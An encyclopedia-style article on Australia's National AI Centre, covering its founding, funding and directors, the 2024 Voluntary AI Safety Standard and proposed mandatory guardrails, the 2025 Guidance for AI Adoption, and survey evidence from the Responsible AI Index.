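# Australia's National AI Centre: responsible AI adoption and voluntary safety guidance

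## What the National AI Centre is, and its first years in CSIRO (2021 to 2024)

The National AI Centre (NAIC) is the Australian government's lead body for helping organisations take up artificial intelligence and use it responsibly. It is a unit of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the industry department). It works with businesses and not-for-profits, and much of its effort goes to small and medium-sized firms. Its staff publish guidance, templates and case studies, run programs, and connect companies that want to use AI with people who can help. Its stated aim, in *About us*, is to help industry "unlock the economic benefits of AI".

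The National AI Centre (NAIC) says on its website that it does not regulate AI, build products or provide technical services. It cannot license AI systems, inspect companies or fine them, and a business that ignores its advice breaks no law by doing so. Laws on matters such as privacy and consumer protection apply to AI as they do to anything else, and other agencies enforce them.

Australian policy distinguishes developers, who build AI models or systems, from deployers, who use them in their own operations or services. A bank that buys a chatbot for its customers to use is a deployer, and the company that built the chatbot is its developer. Most of NAIC's advice is for deployers, since few small firms build their own AI, but it has also run a program for startups that do.

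NAIC spent its first two and a half years outside the department, in CSIRO, the national science agency.

### The founding and the A$53.8 million

In 2019, before NAIC existed, the government published an AI Ethics Framework built on eight voluntary principles. Under these, AI systems should benefit people, society and the environment, respect human rights, treat people fairly, protect privacy and data, and work reliably and safely. People should be able to find out when AI affects them and to challenge its decisions about them, and those responsible for a system should answer for its results. Commonwealth Bank, National Australia Bank, Insurance Australia Group, Telstra, Microsoft and a smaller firm, Flamingo AI, piloted the principles. The principles state aims but leave readers to work out how to achieve them, which NAIC has since tried to explain in much of what it publishes.

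The centre came out of the May 2021 federal budget and the AI Action Plan that followed in June, a package worth A$124.1 million. As part of the government's case, *Australia's AI Action Plan* (Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources, 2021) cited a survey in which 80% of industry leaders expected AI to transform their business, while 63% of businesses had trouble knowing where to start. In *Techtonic 2.0*, the speech launching the plan, the industry minister gave NAIC the job of coordinating the country's AI expertise, bringing businesses together with researchers and attracting investment (Porter, 2021).

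The Action Plan split A$53.8 million between NAIC and four "AI and Digital Capability Centres", which were to give small firms direct access to tools and experts. Price, in the ministerial release *$44 million to build AI and digital capability centres*, gave the four centres' share as A$44 million, at up to A$11 million each, which leaves roughly A$9.8 million for NAIC. Sadler, in *Govt poaches Microsoft AI head to lead new centre*, reported the full A$53.8 million, over four years, as money to establish NAIC. The A$44 million scheme accounted for about four-fifths of that total, but it never opened, as the reporter Brandon How later noted in *AI adoption centres finally unveiled*. The Australian Information Industry Association, a technology lobby group, had wanted at least A$250 million for a national strategy, twice the value of the whole plan.

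Melissa Price, the science and technology minister, launched NAIC on 14 December 2021 inside Data61, CSIRO's data and digital arm. She promised in *Launch of National Artificial Intelligence Centre to back Australia's AI future* that it would connect small and medium firms with "the talent, knowledge and tools to succeed". Sadler reported that the government was calling it the "front door" for the industry. The Action Plan had used that phrase for the four Capability Centres. Officials later used it for a new set of small-business centres and, in 2026, for NAIC's website, AI.gov.au.

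The first director was Stela Solar, an Australian who had spent seven years with Microsoft in the United States, most recently as global director of AI solution sales and strategy. CSIRO (2021) announced that Solar would start in late January 2022. Solar began with a listening tour of researchers, companies, universities and state governments. According to CSIRO's *FAQ* for the new centre, NAIC's early work had three themes: moving businesses from AI pilots to full production, responsible AI, and diversity in the workforce and the systems it builds.

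### What NAIC ran, and what it worked with

NAIC set up the Responsible AI Network itself. Ed Husic, industry minister in the Labor government that had taken office in 2022, launched it on 16 March 2023. It was a community of practice, free of any legal obligation, in which businesses could get guidance, tools, learning modules and coaching from specialists. The material covered law, standards, principles, governance, leadership and technology. CSIRO's *Australia announces world first responsible AI Network to uplift industry* (2023) named nine "knowledge partners" who would supply the expertise:

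- the Australian Industry Group, the Australian Information Industry Association and the Tech Council of Australia, which represent business;
- Data61, the Gradient Institute and the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, which do research;
- Standards Australia, The Ethics Centre and CEDA, an economic think tank.

Part of Solar's case for the network was that international standards bodies had many AI standards on the way. In InnovationAus' *AI ethics alliance to put Australian businesses ahead of global curve*, Solar predicted that these would "catch the commercial sector by surprise". In June 2023 two of the network's partners, NAIC and the Gradient Institute, released a report of practices and resources to help businesses put the 2019 ethics principles into effect. CSIRO introduced it in *New report to help business implement responsible AI*.

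The AI Sprint was a three-month competition for developers that NAIC ran with the startup hub Stone & Chalk and Google Cloud. It opened on 21 February 2024. Startups proposed AI products that addressed national problems such as the cost of living or supply chains, then tried to turn them into prototypes they could demonstrate. According to CSIRO's *AI sprint launched to supercharge solutions for cost of living and* (2024), Stone & Chalk supported the startups, Google Cloud gave technical help, and NAIC contributed AI expertise and the prizes. The top prize was A$300,000 of research and development support from Australian research institutes, rather than cash.

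More than 190 startups entered the National AI Sprint. The organisers cut them to 35 and then to ten finalists (Startup Daily, *Artificial intelligence expert Lee Hickin departs Microsoft to become National AI Centre*, 2025). The winner was Dragonfly Thinking, an Australian National University spin-out that makes a tool for working through complex decisions (ANU, *Dragonfly Thinking wins National AI Sprint*). The other two prize-winners were Kindship, which helps people find their way through the national disability insurance scheme, and Empathetic AI, which had built a tax assistant (Lloyd, *Winners of Australia's first AI Sprint has been unveiled*, 2024). The three shared half a million dollars in support.

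The industry department funded the AI Adopt centres through a competitive grant program, and NAIC did not create or run them. The 2023–24 budget provided A$17 million for up to five centres. In May 2024 Husic announced four, sharing A$16.3 million. Under the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Adopt Program*, each grant ran for up to four years and covered no more than half of a centre's eligible costs. The centres serve small and medium firms in the government's priority industries, such as manufacturing, agriculture and renewable energy. In *Free AI training and advice for small to medium businesses*, Husic described them as a complement to NAIC and said they would take part in its Responsible AI Network.

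The grants below are the amounts that How reported, and the services are those listed in the government's directory of *AI Adopt Centres*.

| Centre | Lead organisation | Grant | Main clients | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARM Hub AI Adopt Centre | Digital Transformation Australia | A$5 million | Manufacturers | Free training, demonstrations and adoption plans; a paid data and AI service |
| Australian Regional AI Network | Redgrid | A$4.2 million | Regional farming, forestry, fishing and renewables firms | Free in-person sessions, online learning, advice |
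| SMEC AI | Boab AI | Just under A$4 million | Medical science, agriculture, renewables and enabling technology firms | Free consultations and short courses; a studio for firms building AI products |
| Safe AI Adoption Model | elevenM | A$3.1 million | Small and medium firms generally | A free online hub of safety and governance tools |

ChannelLife Australia reported in December 2025 that the government's new National AI Plan had expanded NAIC's role, making it responsible for overseeing the program and coordinating all four centres. Bushell-Embling (2026), in *Government launches AI adoption advice hotline for SMEs*, described a free phone line that SMEC AI, one of the centres, opened in July 2026 at an event it hosted with NAIC. Callers explain a business problem in plain language, and an AI voice agent answers with general options.

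There is little evidence of how many businesses this work reached. The Sprint had 190 entrants. At its launch, ARM Hub expected to engage 30,000 small and medium businesses. On leaving NAIC, Solar wrote that its efforts had reached "millions of Australians and thousands of businesses", but gave no breakdown. None of these figures shows whether firms changed how they use AI.

### The move into the industry department

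The federal budget of May 2024 set aside A$39.9 million for the "safe and responsible" adoption of AI. iTnews' *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI* (2024) gave the split as A$21.6 million over four years for a reshaped NAIC and a new AI advisory body, A$15.7 million over two years for policy work and reviews of existing law, and A$2.6 million over three years for national security risks. Information Age's *Profound disappointment over budget's AI funding* reported that industry associations called the total "negligible", at about A$8 million a year. Even shared with the advisory body, the A$21.6 million compared well with NAIC's funding of about A$9.8 million in 2021.

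Along with the funding came a move from CSIRO to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources on 1 July 2024. The department's *Budget 2024-25* explains that the government wanted to connect its AI expertise across policy, programs and outreach, with NAIC as its "flagship organisation for engaging with industry".

NAIC gained no legal powers from the move, but it now spoke for the department instead of CSIRO, which answers to the same minister but has its own board and founding law. It also went from working alongside researchers to working alongside the officials drafting options for AI regulation. By September 2024 NAIC had published its Voluntary AI Safety Standard, while the department was consulting on binding rules for high-risk uses of AI.

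There is a good case for that arrangement, because people who talk to businesses every week know which rules would be workable, and they now sat close to the people writing them. But the centre lost some independence. A unit of a department cannot easily publish advice that goes further than its minister's policy, and the same organisation now had to promote AI, advise on its risks and help decide whether the advice should become law.

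### The advisory body that never met

Outside advice might have offset some of that, and the 2024 budget funded an AI advisory body that was to give the government standing, independent advice from civil society, industry and academia. This body was separate from the temporary AI Expert Group. Husic had appointed that group's twelve specialists to advise on guardrails, meaning duties or practices intended to prevent harm from AI (Husic, 2024, *New artificial intelligence expert group*).

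The government never set up the advisory body. Information Age's *Govt spent $200k on AI group before axing it* describes what happened, using documents that the Senate forced the government to release. By February 2025 the department had narrowed 275 applicants to twelve nominees, and Husic had asked them for paperwork. They then heard nothing for six months. Husic lost the portfolio in May 2025. In August an official asked the office of the new minister, Tim Ayres, for permission to tell all the applicants that the body would not go ahead. An adviser approved telling the twelve nominees but not the other applicants. The selection process had cost A$188,337.

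The public learned of the decision in December 2025, when the department told Liberal senator Jane Hume in a written answer that appointments "will not proceed". In *Labor Silences Business and Panders to Unions on AI*, Hawke (2025), speaking for the opposition, called the decision "a kick in the teeth" for business and accused Ayres of favouring unions. Independent senator David Pocock instead urged ministers to listen more to independent researchers and civil society, according to Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025).

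A spokesperson for Ayres replied that a "more dynamic" approach had superseded the plan. Ministers would consult experts as needed, and a new AI Safety Institute inside the department would test advanced AI systems. This approach addresses a complaint about missing technical skill, but not the concern of Hawke and Pocock, who both wanted people outside government to be consulted regularly.

### From Solar to Hickin

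Solar left NAIC on 15 November 2024, four and a half months after the move, and later joined the consultancy Accenture. In *Gig guide*, Brandon How quoted Husic's thanks for the work of Solar's team on "Australia's first set of AI safety standards".

In March 2025 Husic named Lee Hickin as the next director. Hickin, like Solar, came from Microsoft. According to iTnews' *"Reshaped" National AI Centre to be run by ex-Microsoft Australia CTO*, Hickin spent 18 years there over two stints, including five as chief technology officer for Australia, and most recently led AI technology and policy for Asia. Husic called Hickin "an ideal fit", citing commercial experience and work with governments on AI policy. That work included four years on the New South Wales government's AI Review Committee, which examines the state's own AI projects.

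The committee role drew the only pointed criticism. Information Age's *Gov taps Microsoft's policy chief to lead National AI Centre* reported that Hickin, while serving on the committee and working for Microsoft, had supplied state agencies with Microsoft technology that the committee had concerns about. One example was Insights, a police platform for analysing evidence, which the committee warned could bias investigations against communities that appear more often in surveillance feeds. Hickin thought at the time that the platform could deliver justice faster by speeding up the analysis of evidence, but declined to release Microsoft's internal risk audits of it, or a summary of them. The magazine presented the episode as a sign of how hard it is to promote AI and manage its risks at once, and did not allege wrongdoing. It judged that experience of both made Hickin "a safe pick". Hickin declined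 to comment on whether the government should go ahead with binding AI rules, but had told a Malaysian forum the year before that AI needs both guardrails and flexibility.

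## The Voluntary AI Safety Standard and the mandatory guardrails proposed beside it (2024)

On 5 September 2024, two months after NAIC moved into the industry department, the government released two documents on AI safety. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) (the Standard), NAIC set out ten voluntary guardrails for organisations. The department's proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), listed ten guardrails that the government was considering making mandatory for high-risk AI. The first nine headings were the same on both lists.

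Both documents grew out of a public consultation between June and August 2023. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals. Most submitters thought that voluntary compliance with the 2019 ethics principles was no longer enough for high-risk uses.

The government replied to the consultation on 17 January 2024. According to the law firm Mallesons' summary, *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI*, the government said that existing laws did not deal adequately with the risks and that it would regulate, but it had not decided how. In the meantime, it would work with industry on a voluntary standard. The response itself, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, also promised the expert body that became the temporary AI Expert Group.

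Accounts differ on how much that group did. ADM+S, a university research centre with three members in the group, wrote in *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024) that the group "led the development" of the proposal. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote only that it had developed the guardrails "in consultation with" the group. Another member of the group, Bill Simpson-Young, came from the Gradient Institute, which, with Data61 and the Human Technology Institute, also helped NAIC create the Standard.

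### The ten guardrails

NAIC divided the guardrails into 116 numbered actions, which it later condensed into six practices. Some actions apply once to the whole organisation, and others to every AI system it uses. These are the main ones, with the records that would show an organisation had taken them:

1. Accountability: leaders name someone to own the organisation's use of AI, write an AI strategy, and add policies where existing ones leave gaps. They also work out what training staff need. The records are the written roles, policies and training analysis. The heading includes the word "publish", but none of the actions under it involves publication.
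2. Risk management: the organisation decides how much risk it will accept, then assesses each system for the job it will do. It repeats the assessment when the system or its use changes. It should hold a risk assessment for every system, an impact assessment wherever people could come to harm, and a record of its controls.
3. Data and security: the organisation documents where each system's data came from and what rights it has to use them, including the rights of Indigenous communities over data about them. It also records how it has applied national privacy principles and the Essential Eight, a set of government cybersecurity measures, even to systems it bought.
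4. Testing and monitoring: before launch, the organisation sets measurable pass marks, each linked to a possible harm. The accountable person approves the system only if it meets them. General-purpose systems also need red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The evidence is a register of pass marks, a test report, monitoring logs and a decision on whether the system needs regular audits.
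5. Human oversight: a competent person with the authority to intervene takes charge of each system, and the people who use or run it get training. The organisation writes down its monitoring and intervention requirements before the system starts work.
6. Disclosure: the organisation tells people when they are dealing with AI or when AI plays a part in a decision about them. It labels AI-generated content where people would expect that, and documents how each system makes its use of AI clear.
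7. Challenge: people affected by a system can question its use, complain or ask for a remedy, and a named person oversees their requests. The organisation needs a process that those people know about and a procedure for reviewing complaints. NAIC set no deadline for replies and no right of appeal to an outside body.
8. Supply chain: developers tell deployers about a system's abilities, limits, test results and known biases, while protecting commercial secrets. Deployers tell developers how they will use the system and report faults. Contracts record who is responsible for what.
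9. Records: the organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems, with each one's owner, purpose, data, test results, risks and review dates. An outsider should be able to use it to check whether the organisation follows the guardrails.
10. Stakeholder engagement: the organisation identifies the groups its AI could affect, finds out what they need and keeps consulting them. It looks for bias, poor accessibility and other harms wherever a system deals with people, and records what it finds.

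An organisation must follow all ten guardrails to adopt the Standard in full. But it writes all these records itself, and NAIC appointed nobody to check them.

### Deployers, suppliers and international standards

NAIC wrote the first version mainly for deployers, because feedback during drafting suggested that they needed guidance most. It postponed the more complex advice for developers to the next version.

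Most deployers rely on AI that someone else built, so NAIC added purchasing advice to every guardrail except the first. For instance, a buyer and its supplier agree on who will monitor the system under guardrail 4, and on how to handle disputed outcomes under guardrail 7. They put these terms in their contract or project documents. A developer that signs such a contract has a legal duty to its customer, even though the Standard imposes none.

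That works best for buyers with bargaining power. A large bank can probably negotiate over testing and data, but a shop that subscribes to a global company's chatbot will more often have to accept the seller's terms.

Much of the Standard's content comes from two existing documents. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the roles, policies and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST, is a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing AI risks. NAIC's footnotes link many of the 116 actions to clauses of the ISO standard and a handful to the NIST framework. The inventory in guardrail 9, for example, draws on both. A company that follows either document would find much of the Standard familiar.

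The Department of Industry, Science and Resources overstated the benefit of this by telling businesses, on its web page for the Standard, that if they comply with it, "they will also comply with international laws". ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework are not laws, and following them does not satisfy every duty in laws such as the European Union's AI Act. The Standard itself is more careful and warns that organisations may also have to comply with the laws of other countries.

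### A worked example: NewCo's chatbot

NAIC illustrated the guardrails with four fictional cases. The first is about NewCo, an online retailer with 50 employees and a turnover of A$3.5 million. Before a big product launch, its head of sales wants a chatbot to answer routine questions about deliveries, returns and discount codes.

In the version where NewCo ignores the Standard, it buys a chatbot and launches it within a week. The chatbot asks customers for their gender and offers unauthorised discounts only to those who answer "male". Customer service staff know nothing about the discounts and refuse to honour them. Thousands of people complain, and NewCo may have breached consumer, privacy and discrimination law.

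In the other version, the head of sales takes training, consults staff and customers, and tests the chatbot with a planned discount. The test reveals the bias, so NewCo keeps the chatbot away from customers and lets staff use it to look up answers.

NAIC applied only guardrails 1 to 4 and 10 to this case. The table extends the reasoning to all ten.

| Guardrail | What it could catch | What could still go wrong |
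|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | A rushed launch with no clear owner | A trained manager can still approve a faulty product |
| 2. Risk management | Foreseeable problems, such as promises that staff will not honour | Nobody thinks of the harm in advance |
| 3. Data and security | Questions about gender that NewCo has no need to ask | The chatbot guesses gender from a customer's name |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Discounts that go only to men | The tests leave out another group that the chatbot treats badly |
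| 5. Human oversight | Odd discounts, if someone is watching and can switch the chatbot off | Many customers lose out before anyone notices |
| 6. Disclosure | Customers mistaking the chatbot for a person | Customers know it is AI and still get unequal prices |
| 7. Challenge | Refused discounts, through complaints | Women who never hear of the discount do not complain |
| 8. Supply chain | Biases the developer already knows about | The developer has not found the fault |
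| 9. Records | The cause of the failure, afterwards | The harm has already happened |
| 10. Stakeholder engagement | Staff confusion over what the chatbot may offer | People cannot warn about behaviour they have not seen |

Testing is the most important step in this example, and it succeeds only because someone chose a measure of fairness beforehand. In NAIC's story, NewCo tests the chatbot before assessing its risks, whereas under guardrail 4 organisations base their tests on harms they have already identified. A real firm that copied NewCo's order might never think to compare the discounts offered to men and women.

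Another case better shows the value of consulting people. EcoRetail, a chain of 15 stores, considers using facial recognition to spot shoplifters. The seller reports 99% accuracy, which at 300 visitors a day could mean three mistaken identifications daily. When staff ask whether that figure holds for everyone, they learn that accuracy falls to 95% for some racial groups, which makes the error rate for those groups five times as high as the reported rate. EcoRetail decides not to buy the system.

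### What the government proposed to make compulsory

The proposals paper covered two kinds of high-risk AI. The first was AI with a known or foreseeable use that could do serious harm. To judge this, an organisation would consider the risk to:

- a person's human rights;
- a person's physical or mental health or safety;
- a person's legal position, reputation or similarly important interests;
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups;
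- the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law.

It would then weigh how severe and widespread each effect could be. Software that decides whether a job applicant is suitable would count as high-risk, but software that fills in payroll forms from timesheets probably would not. The European Union and Canada had instead listed particular high-risk uses. A list is easier to apply but can include harmless uses and miss new ones. The department asked which approach people preferred.

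The second kind was general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use or adapt for many purposes, such as those behind ChatGPT. The department proposed applying the guardrails to all such models, reasoning that nobody can foresee everything they might do. It also asked about narrower tests, such as the amount of computing power behind a model or the advice of a scientific panel.

The voluntary and proposed mandatory guardrails shared nine headings, but the mandatory version set stricter duties under them. Developers would have to disclose their data sources and keep illegal material out of training data. Organisations would have to give their records to regulators on request. Any company training one of the most advanced models would have to tell the government if the model might develop dangerous abilities.

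The two lists differ in the tenth guardrail, which is stakeholder engagement in the Standard and conformity assessment in the proposals paper. A conformity assessment would check that a high-risk system meets the other guardrails before it goes on the market. The developer, an independent assessor or a government body could carry it out, and the organisation would then receive a certificate. The organisation would repeat the assessment periodically and after any major change.

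A conformity assessment makes most sense when backed by law, because someone has to decide who may assess and what happens to a system that fails. NAIC therefore left it out of the Standard and had organisations prepare for it through better testing and records. The department called engagement with affected people "critical" in the proposals paper but did not give it a separate guardrail. It wrote only that "consideration should also be given to including workers" when assessing the effects of AI at work.

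The department offered three ways to put the guardrails into law:

- Amend existing laws one by one. Businesses and regulators already know these laws, and each could suit its own industry. But the changes could be slow and inconsistent, and many existing laws do not reach the companies that develop AI.
- Pass a framework law that defines high-risk AI and the guardrails once. Other laws would then have to refer to it before anyone could enforce it. Definitions would be consistent, but existing regulators would still be limited to their current fields.
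- Pass a single AI Act with its own duties and an independent regulator. This would cover developers directly and close the gaps between industries. It would also take time and money to set up, and could duplicate existing rules unless Parliament exempted industries that already had equivalent ones.

### What the Standard was worth without a law

The government presented the Standard as a head start, saying in an announcement carried by Scimex (2024) that it would give businesses "certainty ahead of implementing mandatory guardrails". A firm that already tested its AI systems and kept an inventory of them would have less to do when the guardrails became law, so even a sceptical manager had a reason to spend money on voluntary steps.

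NAIC published the Standard with a disclaimer that it did not commit the government to any course of action, and the government dropped the mandatory guardrails in 2025. The work firms had done to follow the Standard could still make their AI safer, but it no longer prepared them for a particular law.

Even so, a voluntary standard can have legal consequences. A judge in a negligence case could, but need not, treat it as evidence of what a careful organisation does. A company that falsely advertises that it follows the Standard could breach consumer law's ban on misleading conduct. If two companies write a guardrail into a contract, it binds them both.

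NAIC also pointed to existing law, using the hotel-booking site Trivago as an example. Trivago told customers it would help them find the best deal, but its algorithm also gave weight to how much booking sites paid, and customers often did not see the cheapest room first. In 2022 the Federal Court ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million for misleading them. The proposed guardrails were meant to prevent this kind of harm rather than address it afterwards in court.

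### The first responses

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave people four weeks to comment, until 4 October 2024. It received more than 300 submissions, according to its *Published responses*.

Business groups accepted the case for some rules but wanted them kept narrow. *Submission Response to the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024), from the employer body Ai Group, praised the government's "proactive approach" and warned against "undue burdens on companies", especially small ones. The department shared part of this concern and had asked whether small firms could keep simpler records. The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA, 2024) suggested listing beneficial uses that would not be classed as high-risk, starting with AI that defends against cyberattacks. *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024),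 from the payments industry body AusPayNet, was more supportive, giving general support to the framework and to judging AI by principles and risk.

The plan to cover every general-purpose model drew a more specific objection. The University of Sydney said it ran several chatbots and agents built on such models and considered none of them risky enough to need legislation. It asked whether the rules would cover everything built on a general-purpose model or only the model itself. The same question applies to NewCo's chatbot, because advice about deliveries is hardly high-risk but the plan would treat the underlying model as high-risk. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* also asked for clearer definitions.

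Researchers and consumer advocates were more open to new laws. Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, agreed with the government that neither Australia's laws nor its enforcement systems were fit for purpose. Reddy, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Response to proposals paper on introducing mandatory guardrails for AI*, supported a risk-based approach for uses such as healthcare, transport, policing and finance. The consumer group CHOICE, which NAIC had consulted on the Standard, wanted mandatory guardrails for the whole supply chain and economy-wide laws.

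## The shorter guidance of 2025, the AI.gov.au site and the evidence on practice

NAIC started work on a replacement for the Voluntary AI Safety Standard in late 2024, within months of publishing it, to add the advice for developers that it had postponed. During the consultation, technical experts and companies well advanced with AI said the Standard was useful for checking their own procedures. Most businesses wanted something shorter and plainer, and some asked for more help with buying AI and marking AI-generated content. On 21 October 2025 NAIC published the *Guidance for AI Adoption* (the Guidance), which is also voluntary and replaces the ten guardrails with six practices.

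### Six practices in two versions

The Guidance comes in two versions. The ten-page Foundations version is for small businesses, not-for-profits and others new to AI. The National AI Centre divided its 30 actions into 13 for getting started and 17 "next steps". The 53-page Implementation version is for governance staff and technical experts. It has 74 numbered instructions, many with several parts, compared with 116 actions in the Standard.

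A business that begins with Foundations would do the following:

1. Decide who is accountable: put a senior leader in charge of AI governance and write an AI policy. Naming a person for every system comes later.
2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly: work out whom its AI could affect and how, and give those people a way to report problems and challenge decisions.
3. Measure and manage risks: screen its uses of AI to find the ones that need closer attention. Full risk assessments come later.
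4. Share essential information: keep a register of its AI systems, including AI embedded in other software, and tell people when it uses AI.
5. Test and monitor: ask suppliers for proof of testing, test each system before launch, watch it afterwards, and extend existing data and cybersecurity rules to it.
6. Maintain human control: have someone oversee each system, with a way to pause it, override it or shut it down.

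The amount of effort depends on how the AI is used. NAIC gives the example of a chatbot that answers simple questions during business hours, when a staff member can watch it. This use is low-risk, but the risk grows if the same chatbot takes harder questions around the clock with nobody watching.

The Implementation guidance is more specific. Before launching a system it has bought, a deployer should ask the supplier for its test methods and results, compare them with its own acceptance criteria, and get written approval, with reasons, from the person accountable for the system. A developer of general-purpose AI should test its models more thoroughly as they become more capable. Its tests might cover whether a model can help with cyberattacks or reveal dangerous information about chemical, biological or nuclear materials. Every organisation should also plan for retiring a system by setting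 out what would trigger the shutdown, who would manage it, which services depend on the system and what data to keep.

NAIC supplied templates for an AI policy and an AI register, and a screening tool for deciding how much oversight each use needs. It also listed existing laws that may apply to common harms. Some of these laws overlap with the practices. For example, privacy law will include transparency rules for some automated decisions from 10 December 2026, so some organisations will be legally required to disclose things that practice 4 only recommends disclosing.

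NAIC had help from CSIRO, where it was previously based. In *Collaboration with the National AI Centre (NAIC)*, the Privacy Technology Group at CSIRO's Data61 says it led the work on the parts of practice 4 about explaining AI systems and being open about AI-generated content. When the Guidance came out, the part on AI-generated content was a single instruction that referred readers to a forthcoming guide. CSIRO says that guide, *Being clear about AI-generated content*, covers labels, watermarks and metadata. According to the Gradient Institute's *Impact Report 2025*, NAIC had also engaged the institute in July 2025 to help write practical advice on using AI safely.

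### What happened to the ten guardrails

NAIC published a crosswalk that matches each action in the Standard to its place in Implementation. The table condenses it.

| Guardrail in the Standard | Practice with most of its actions | Other practices |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | 1. Decide who is accountable | 2, 6 |
| 2. Risk management | 3. Measure and manage risks | 1, 2, 4 |
| 3. Data and security | 5. Test and monitor | 3 |
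| 4. Testing and monitoring | 5. Test and monitor | 1, 2, 4 |
| 5. Human oversight | 1. Decide who is accountable | 5 |
| 6. Disclosure | 4. Share essential information | 3 |
| 7. Challenge | 2. Understand impacts and plan | 1, 4 |
| 8. Supply chain | 4. Share essential information | 1 |
| 9. Records | 4. Share essential information | 1, 3, 5, 6 |
| 10. Stakeholder engagement | 2. Understand impacts and plan | 3, 4, 5 |

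Oddly, the crosswalk maps none of the actions on human oversight to practice 6, on human control. Several entries also cite clauses that do not exist in the published text, such as 2.4.2 and 3.5.2. NAIC says that Implementation includes every practice from the Standard, and it does cover every guardrail's subject. But a company that built its procedures on the Standard will have to find some of the replacements itself.

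The main addition is advice for developers. Fifteen of the 74 instructions are wholly or partly for them. Developers should give deployers a way to report faults, build in controls that let a person intervene, and restrict access to model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Developers of general-purpose models should also share their training data sources and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The instructions on retiring a system also appear to be new, since the crosswalk doesn't link them to anything in the Standard.

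In the shorter guidance, NAIC dropped the four fictional cases, including NewCo's chatbot, and kept only one-line examples. Only a few scattered clauses of the Standard's purchasing advice remain in Implementation, even though businesses had asked for more of it. Stakeholder engagement and record-keeping, each a guardrail in the Standard, are now parts of broader practices, and the title no longer includes the word "safety".

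The bigger change is what NAIC expects of a beginner. Adopting the Standard in full meant following all ten guardrails, whereas Foundations tells readers they need not do everything at once. A firm that stops after the 13 starting actions will have screened its uses of AI without fully assessing the risks of any of them, and may not have trained the people who oversee them. NewCo, for example, would know to consider unfair decisions and test its chatbot, but only Implementation would tell it to set pass marks that reflect the risks. The shorter version is still a sensible trade-off if small firms use it, because completing 13 actions protects customers better than leaving a list of 116 unread.

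### AI.gov.au

NAIC opened AI.gov.au on 7 May 2026 as part of the government's National AI Plan. In *A new front door for AI in Australia*, Hickin (2026) wrote that many people were unsure how much governance they needed and which AI capabilities were worth paying for. The first release was mainly for small and medium firms and not-for-profits. According to Lab Online's *AI.gov.au launches to help safe and responsible AI use* (2026), businesses can use the site to work out where AI might add value, plan how to use it, prepare their staff, and find tools and case studies. The Safe AI Adoption Model, one of the four AI Adopt centres, contributed some of the content.

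The site also has its own edition of Implementation, a set of screening questions and a dashboard of survey results on AI use. NAIC is working with Infoxchange, a not-for-profit technology group, to help charities use AI safely. In August 2026 it also partnered with National Australia Bank (NAB) to teach small-business owners and their staff. Hickin (2026), in *Building AI capability through collaboration*, cited the bank's finding that one in five small and medium firms using AI reported "transformational improvements". In the same research, their workforces scored 3.8 out of 10 for readiness.

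### The Responsible AI Index

The best-known evidence on whether Australian organisations use AI responsibly is the Responsible AI Index, which NAIC sponsors. The Gradient Institute and Ethical AI Advisory produced the first edition in 2021, with funding from IAG and Telstra. The 416 organisations it covered had a mean score of 62 out of 100. A second edition followed in 2023. The research firm Fifth Quadrant changed the scoring for 2024, so the lower scores since then do not show a decline.

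Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024) is based on a survey of 413 people who make decisions about AI strategy, who answered a 15-minute online questionnaire in March and April 2024. They came from a commercial panel, and all worked for organisations with at least 20 employees that were using AI or introducing it. The survey covered 38 practices in five areas: accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, and explainability (which includes letting people challenge decisions). Each practice earned two points if the organisation had done it and one if it planned to. Fifth Quadrant then rescaled each area to 20 points, for a total out of 100.

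The mean score was 44. Fifth Quadrant classed 16% of organisations as Emerging (below 25), 48% as Developing (25 to 49), 28% as Implementing (50 to 69) and 8% as Leading (70 or more). These scores are generous because plans earn points. An organisation that had done nothing yet, but planned to do everything, would score 50 and count as Implementing.

The edition became known for a gap between 78% and 29%. Fifth Quadrant gave respondents eight statements, one for each of the government's AI ethics principles, and picked one practice to go with each. On average, 78% of respondents agreed with each statement and 29% had carried out the matching practice. This differs from what Abbott (2024) reported in *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, which was that 78% of businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, and that "in only 29% of cases was this correct".

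Some of the pairs are revealing. For instance, 82% agreed that their AI systems were "human centered at their core", but only 22% had assessed the risks and opportunities for human rights. Others are a poor match. Fifth Quadrant compared the 84% who said their systems complied with privacy and security rules with the 31% who had reported a security weakness in an AI system, but a company can obey privacy law without ever having found a weakness to report. The gap is good evidence that organisations rate themselves highly and have done much less than the ethics principles call for, though it does not show that most of them were wrong about their own systems.

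Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), the latest edition, surveyed 418 respondents in April and May 2025, about seven months after the Standard came out. Fifth Quadrant expanded its list of practices to 45 to match the guardrails. The mean score slipped to 43. The Leading group grew from 8% to 12%, while the Implementing group shrank from 28% to 23%. Organisations with at least 1,000 employees averaged 47, and those with 20 to 99 averaged 40. NAIC attributed the 78% and 29% figures to this edition when it explained why it had rewritten the Standard, but they come from the previous edition.

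In the 2025 edition, 58% of respondents were highly confident that their organisation kept AI under human control. Fifth Quadrant compared them with the 23% that had oversight measures designed for self-learning or autonomous systems, a gap of 35 points. But 37% had some way for a person to intervene in AI decisions, which is closer to what respondents were asked about. Using that figure cuts the gap to 21 points.

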